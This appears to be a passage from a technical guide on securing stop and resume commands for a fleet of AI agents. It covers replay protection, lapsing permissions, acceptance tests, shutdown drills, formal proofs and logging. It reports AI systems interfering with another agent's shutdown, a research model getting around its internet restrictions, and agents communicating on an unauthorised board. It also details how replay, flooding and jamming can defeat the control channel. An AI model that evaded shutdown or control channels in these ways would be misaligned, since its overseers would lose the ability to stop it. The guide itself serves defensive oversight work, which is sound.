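The extra signature makes false stops last longer. If finding a second person takes 20 minutes, each false stop costs about \$8,300 more at \$25,000 an hour, but this raises the threshold for obeying a doubtful stop only from 0.99% to 1.15%. The night shift is a bigger problem, because a lone dispatcher may be tempted to borrow a colleague's key. The operator needs a second person on call, and the two should sign on separate machines so that an intruder on one console can't supply both signatures.

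### Permission that lapses

The other measures all work only if a stop command or a person can reach the agents. An operator can avoid this dependence by giving the agents a permission to run that expires unless renewed. This permission works like a heartbeat and needs the same replay protection. An attacker who blocks every stop can then keep the agents running only until the last permission expires.

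If permissions last 60 seconds and each of the 2,000 agents acts every 5 seconds, the fleet can take up to 24,000 more actions before it halts. A stop that arrives within 6 seconds allows at most 2,400. Letting permissions expire therefore works best as a backup for when an attacker has blocked the stop.

It also turns a network failure into a false stop. In a flood that lets 5% of messages through, a supervising program that sends a renewal every 10 seconds gets six attempts before the permission expires. The chance that all six fail is

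$$0.95^6 \approx 74\%,$$

and the fleet would probably halt. With an attempt every second, the chance falls to about 5%.

Someone who jams radio signals can also halt robots. RCAN's local safety halt makes this easier, because about 2.7 seconds of jamming will halt a robot that is waiting for the acknowledgement of a stop, or even of a resume. The jammer has to be nearby and can cause only one halt per restart, and allowing these halts is usually better than letting the same jammer block a genuine stop. Longer timeouts would reduce false stops from ordinary interference, but would let a robot move for longer when the link has failed.

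RCAN version 1.1 requires a robot to stop safely if it loses the control connection for longer than the session lasts. How long the robot may keep running matters more than whether such a rule exists. Read literally, the rule and RCAN's session lengths allow a robot to continue for 8 hours after losing contact with its owner, and indefinitely after losing contact with its creator.

A program that renews the permission automatically can keep the agents running when nobody is watching them. The operator can require two kinds of renewal, one from the supervising program every few seconds and one from a person at the start of each shift. The console should remind the dispatcher half an hour before the shift renewal expires, because otherwise the fleet will halt whenever the person who renews it arrives late.

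## Testing the channel and watching it in use

To test replay protection with a resume command, the reviewer has to send the command, stop the fleet, then send the same command again and watch the agents. Without the stop, the agents would keep running whether the gateway obeyed the second copy or refused it. Even if the gateway refuses the copy, its identifier cache may never have worked, because the gateway may have refused the copy for naming an old stop.

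To find such faults, the reviewer needs a test version of the gateway that runs every check on each message and reports all the results instead of ending at the first failure. The reviewer should then repeat the tests on the version that will control the real agents.

### An acceptance test for the fleet

| Action | Expected result | What a failure reveals | Rule explained under |
|---|---|---|---|
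| Stop, resume, stop again, then resend the resume | Fleet stays stopped; the identifier, challenge and stop name all fail | Which of these defences is missing | Sorting commands |
| Send a resume dated 3.9 s ahead of the gateway's clock, stop the fleet, and resend the resume 13.5 s after the first copy | Refused; the timestamp passes but the cache reports a copy | The gateway deletes identifiers after 10 s, not 14 s | Processed identifiers |
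| Resend the same resume at 14.5 s | Refused as too old | The window is wider than the operator intended | Timestamp window |
| Hold a new resume back for 15 s before any gateway sees it | Refused because the challenge has expired | The gateway detects copies but not delay | Nonces and challenges |
| Resend an accepted command with its fields reordered and its signature in another text encoding | Refused as a copy or as invalid | The cache and the signature check use different data, as in several OpenClaw flaws | Encodings, restarts and servers |
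| Send "raise agent 12's limit by 10" to two gateways at once | Limit rises by 10; the shared store reports one new entry and one copy | Gateways look up and record identifiers in separate steps | Encodings, restarts and servers |
| Have a gateway accept that command, kill its program, restart it and resend the command within 10 s | Copy refused; a new stop works immediately | The record was only in memory | Encodings, restarts and servers |
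| Move the gateway's clock forward 11 s, then send a stop and a resume | Stop obeyed, resume refused, clock alarm raised | A wrong clock can block a stop | Timestamp window |
| Move the clock back an hour, then send a new stop and an hour-old resume | Stop obeyed, resume refused, clock alarm raised | Timestamps are the only defence against old resumes | Timestamp window |
| Fill a heartbeat key's quota, then resend a dispatcher's latest command and send a new stop | Copy refused, stop obeyed | Senders share one cache | Processed identifiers |
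| Disconnect the shared store, then send a stop and a resume | Stop obeyed and saved locally, resume refused | A stop depends on the store, or a resume doesn't | Encodings, restarts and servers |
| Send a forgery with a genuine command's identifier, then the genuine command | Genuine command obeyed | The gateway records identifiers before checking signatures | Order of checks |
| Send each gateway 100,000 forgeries and 5,000 signed heartbeats a second, then press stop | Every agent halts within the operator's limit | Stops share a queue, a token bucket or a line with other traffic | Order of checks; rate limits |

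The test with two gateways can miss a fault by chance. Suppose a faulty gateway takes 1 millisecond between looking up an identifier and recording it, and the two copies arrive at random, up to 10 milliseconds apart. Only about one attempt in ten exposes the fault, and a run of 20 attempts misses it 12% of the time. If the test version of the gateway pauses for a second between the two steps, the fault appears every time.

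The reviewer should also repeat the restart test by cutting the power. When only the gateway's program stops, the operating system can still write recent data to disk, but a power cut loses whatever was in memory. If the restart takes too long, the reviewer should set the test clock back so that the copy still passes the timestamp check.

### What to measure

The most important measurement is the time between pressing stop and the last action by any agent. It should be taken from the systems the agents act on. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and a dashboard that shows no agent activity would not show that the payment is still going through.

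Two clocks in the fleet can differ by 4 seconds, which is a large error when a stop should take about 6 seconds. In a drill, the same machine should therefore send the stop and receive the agents' simulated actions, so that one clock times both. It should keep recording for several minutes in case a delayed task starts.

The operator should report the median and worst-case delay, with and without a flood. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend also reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles, because rare long delays can disrupt a robot even when the average is low. They have reported no timings for their own system.

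OpenAI introduced Control Room in November 2026 to stop research jobs. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that job. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. OpenAI reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) that output can continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop instruction, because authorisations are cached. In the fleet of 2,000 agents, each acting every 5 seconds, a 35-second delay would allow 14,000 more actions.

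The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, or actions based on output the model has already produced. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's own program may keep running. It also reports that OpenAI hasn't published independent results under different conditions or a count of stops caused by false alerts.

An incident in September shows that the whole process can take much longer. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model got around its internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

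The other measures need a normal value and an alarm level. The following are reasonable starting points for the fleet:

| Measure | Normal value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine commands refused | A few a day | Any stop, or three commands from one sender in 10 minutes |
| Clock offset | Below 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Cache occupancy | Up to about 700 entries | 1,400 entries, or one sender at half its quota |
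| Stop–resume cycles for the whole fleet | Two a year | A second stop from the same key within a day |
| Stops without an acknowledgement | None | 12 s after the first attempt |

RCAN requires each robot to publish whether its clock is synchronised and the clock's last known drift in milliseconds, so a supervising program can collect the clock offset automatically. A robot whose clock is not synchronised must also log a warning every 60 seconds. But RCAN tolerates 5 seconds of drift, so the fleet would need its own, lower alarm threshold.

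### Shutdown drills for AI agents

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should test their controls before deploying them. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that shutdown mechanisms, monitors and logs work. The practices also include drills and independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

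Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop has lost its access and is doing nothing. It recommends that organisations run the drill on agents working as a team. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

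An experiment with 17 AI models also supports testing agents together. *AI 'kill switch' explained*, in the Financial Express, reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These were controlled tests, so they don't show how often deployed agents would interfere.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill in more detail:

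1. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Somebody checks independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the agent's subtasks have ended and the logs recorded it all.

This drill would catch an agent that had handed its work to another program. The operator could take the pass mark from *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about defence systems. It proposes that people must be able to stop unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires, and must demonstrate this under stress.

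The drill should begin with the alert and include whoever has the authority to order a stop. Financial Express describes a paper in which Oren Perez found no usable stop in about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents. Perez argues that the missing element in four out of five of those cases was legal, not technical. OpenAI's September incident also involved doubt about whether to stop.

These proposals mostly test what happens after a stop arrives. The fleet's operator can combine them with the acceptance test by running Tsipursky's drill during a flood and then trying to restart the agents with a recorded resume command. The drill should use an ordinary stop command, because one marked as a drill may trigger different code.

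California may eventually require outside checks as well. Its September order also seeks independent, ongoing verification that shutdown mechanisms work, Financial Express reports.

### How much a drill can prove

If a stop fails with probability $p$ and each drill is independent, the chance that $n$ drills all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still consistent with $n$ successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

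$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The operator needs about 3,000 drills without a failure to claim that at most 1 stop in 1,000 fails. At one drill a week, this would take 58 years. If every drill idled the live fleet for two hours at a cost of \$50,000, the total would be \$150 million. A test copy of the fleet that stops and resumes once a minute can finish 3,000 drills in 50 hours.

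If one drill fails, the operator needs about 4,700 drills in total to support the same claim. In practice, the operator should restart the count, because repairing the fault changes the system.

The formula also applies to stopping times. With 95% confidence, at most about $3/n$ of stops take longer than the slowest of $n$ drills. After 30 drills, as many as one stop in ten could still be slower than anything the operator has measured.

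Three thousand runs in one weekend, all with the same laptop and key, aren't independent, and they are unlikely to reveal failures caused by an expired key, a new firewall rule or a dispatcher who can't find the button. Drills that include people should therefore vary the console, the shift and the network connection. There will be few such drills, though, and a year of successful monthly ones shows only that the failure rate is below about 22%, at 95% confidence.

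The formula also doesn't cover an attacker, who doesn't choose conditions at random. If a stop fails only when two messages arrive within the same millisecond, random drills may never reveal the failure, but an attacker can try to cause it every time.

### What formal analysis adds

A formal proof can cover every order in which an attacker might send, block or repeat messages. The property to prove is injective agreement, which the computer scientist Gavin Lowe defined in 1997. On a control channel, it means that each command a gateway accepts matches exactly one sending by the dispatcher. If $m$ is a command with its identifier, $d$ the dispatcher, $g$ the gateway, and $i$ and $j$ are moments in time, then

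$$\mathrm{Accept}(g,d,m)@i \Rightarrow \exists\, j<i:\ \mathrm{Send}(d,g,m)@j\ \wedge\ \neg\exists\, i'\neq i:\ \mathrm{Accept}(g,d,m)@i'.$$

The first part rules out forgeries and the second rules out replays. The resume signed at 14:02 and replayed at 14:31 violates the second part, because the gateway accepts it twice although it was sent only once. The statement has to include the gateway because each of the three gateways should accept a fleet stop once.

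Tamarin and ProVerif are programs that check such properties. Both model an attacker who can read, block, alter and replay every message but cannot sign without the key.

In Tamarin, the analyst writes the protocol as rules, such as "if the gateway has an unused challenge and receives a valid resume, it uses up the challenge and accepts". Tamarin then starts from a violation of the property being checked and searches backwards for a sequence of steps that could have led to it. If every sequence ends in a contradiction, the property holds for any number of messages. If Tamarin finds a sequence that works, it outputs the attack step by step. On a complicated protocol, it may run indefinitely without an answer.

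ProVerif translates the protocol into logical clauses and checks whether each accepted message matches a separate sending. The translation simplifies the protocol, so ProVerif may report an attack that is impossible in the actual protocol, or may not reach a result.

A proof of injective agreement leaves several gaps, including delayed delivery. The resume command that an attacker blocked at 14:20 and delivered at 23:00 satisfies injective agreement because it was sent once and accepted once. To rule this out, the analyst has to add a second property, such as that the gateway issued the challenge before the dispatcher signed and that no stop has arrived since.

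A gateway that refuses everything also satisfies injective agreement, since it never accepts anything twice. Tamarin can confirm that at least one stop could succeed, but not that a stop will get through during a flood of messages, because neither tool represents queues, processing time or network capacity.

The model can also leave out the cache. An analyst may state that the gateway never accepts the same identifier twice, which assumes a cache with unlimited memory that never loses an entry. The proof then succeeds even if the real gateway deletes entries 4 seconds too early. Modelling deletions and restarts explicitly is harder but can expose such faults. Checking the 14-second lifetime still requires the earlier calculation or a tool that models time.

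Chepuri and Srivastava's paper on authorising robot missions defines replay as a game:

1. A challenger issues a signed mission with a new identifier and nonce, and activates it.
2. The attacker may let the mission finish and keeps the signed mission and all public data about it.
3. The challenger records the mission as completed, revoked or expired.
4. The attacker wins if the gate later accepts the same mission again.

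The proof that the attacker cannot win depends almost entirely on assuming that the registry is intact. It is still useful because it identifies the registry as the part that must not fail, but it does not cover flooding, which the model excludes.

Their experiments provide little evidence about replay. In 240 live trials, none of which involved replay, attackers tried to make two AI models depart from a robot's mission. The models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. One of the paper's eleven hand-built attacks was a replay, which succeeded against a safety check alone and failed against the full system. The system's unit tests also covered replay.

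Even if the 109 trials were independent, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.7%, and many came from the same few templates. The gate accepted all seven legitimate actions in the hand-built set, but that result is consistent with a gate that wrongly refuses up to 35% of legitimate actions. An operator who wants to use such a gate for stops would need to test it on far more genuine commands.

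Testing also found a mistake that the proof could not. In an early scenario, the gate let a robot return to base because the mission lacked the intended low-battery condition. Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, resent the captured action and confirmed that the gate refused it. The fleet's operator should likewise keep every message that exposed a fault and resend it after each software update.

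### What to log for a refused message

For each refused message with a valid signature, the gateway should record:

- the sender, the command, the target agents and the identifier
- the message's timestamp, the gateway's time on arrival and the estimated clock offset
- the network address and the gateway that received it
- the check that failed and, for a copy, when and from where the original arrived
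- a hash of the whole message, to show whether two copies are identical

The log should omit the signature, because anyone who could read a complete message dated in the future could resend it when that time came. A hash identifies the message without making it reusable. The log should also omit login tokens, unused challenges and customer data. If the signature is invalid, the gateway should label the sender's name as unverified, so that a forger can't make a dispatcher look responsible.

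An agent must not be able to change these records. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that the US agencies' October guide calls for tamper-resistant logs, trusted timestamps and a record of actions that agents attempted but controls blocked. NIST may update its log-management guide for AI systems (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

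Chepuri and Srivastava include in each record a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record alters every later hash. An intruder could still delete the whole log or write a new chain, so Chepuri and Srivastava also periodically sign the latest hash or store it with a separate service. If each of the fleet's gateways sent its latest hash to an outside machine every minute, an intruder could remove at most the last minute of records unnoticed.

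Logs also have to be kept long enough for someone to discover an incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company writes that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to police went unnoticed for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach. RCAN's example settings keep records for 90 days, which would have been too short in Google's case. A year of the fleet's messages, at 200 bytes each, takes about 315 gigabytes.

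### Telling an attack from a fault

The operator can also check real logs for injective agreement every day, by comparing the commands each console recorded sending with those each gateway recorded accepting. An accepted command that no console recorded sending suggests a stolen key. If the same gateway accepted a command twice but a console sent it only once, a replay got through. If a command was sent but never accepted, either the network lost it or a gateway refused it. Among these, the operator can count the genuine commands that were refused.

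Refusals usually need a quicker diagnosis:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All of one sender's new messages look about 12 s old | The sender's clock is slow |
| Messages from every sender shift by the same amount at one gateway | That gateway's clock is wrong, through a fault or an attack on its time source |
| One message is 40 s old but the sender's next ones are normal | A network delay, or somebody held the message back |
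| Repeats come from the original address and end after an acknowledgement | Normal retries |
| Repeats of every kind of command continue after acknowledgements | A client with faulty retry code |
| Copies of resumes or higher limits arrive from a new address after an acknowledgement | Replay |
| Invalid signatures arrive at one sender's usual rate and address | An outdated key |
| Invalid signatures arrive at many times the normal rate | Flooding |

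The apparent age of messages is often the best clue for telling a replay from a slow clock. If the sender's clock is slow, each new message looks old by about the same amount, whereas a replayed message keeps its original timestamp, so each later copy looks older. A new address is weaker evidence of a replay, since a dispatcher's laptop may have changed networks.

The alarm level for ordinary duplicates has to allow for lost acknowledgements. The fleet's 4,320 duplicates a day average 3 a minute. If they arrive independently, an alarm set at 10 a minute would give a false alarm more than once a day, and one set at 12 about once every ten days. Real losses tend to cluster when the network is bad, so the operator should adjust the level after a few weeks of use. A copied resume command from an unfamiliar address should alert the staff the first time it happens.
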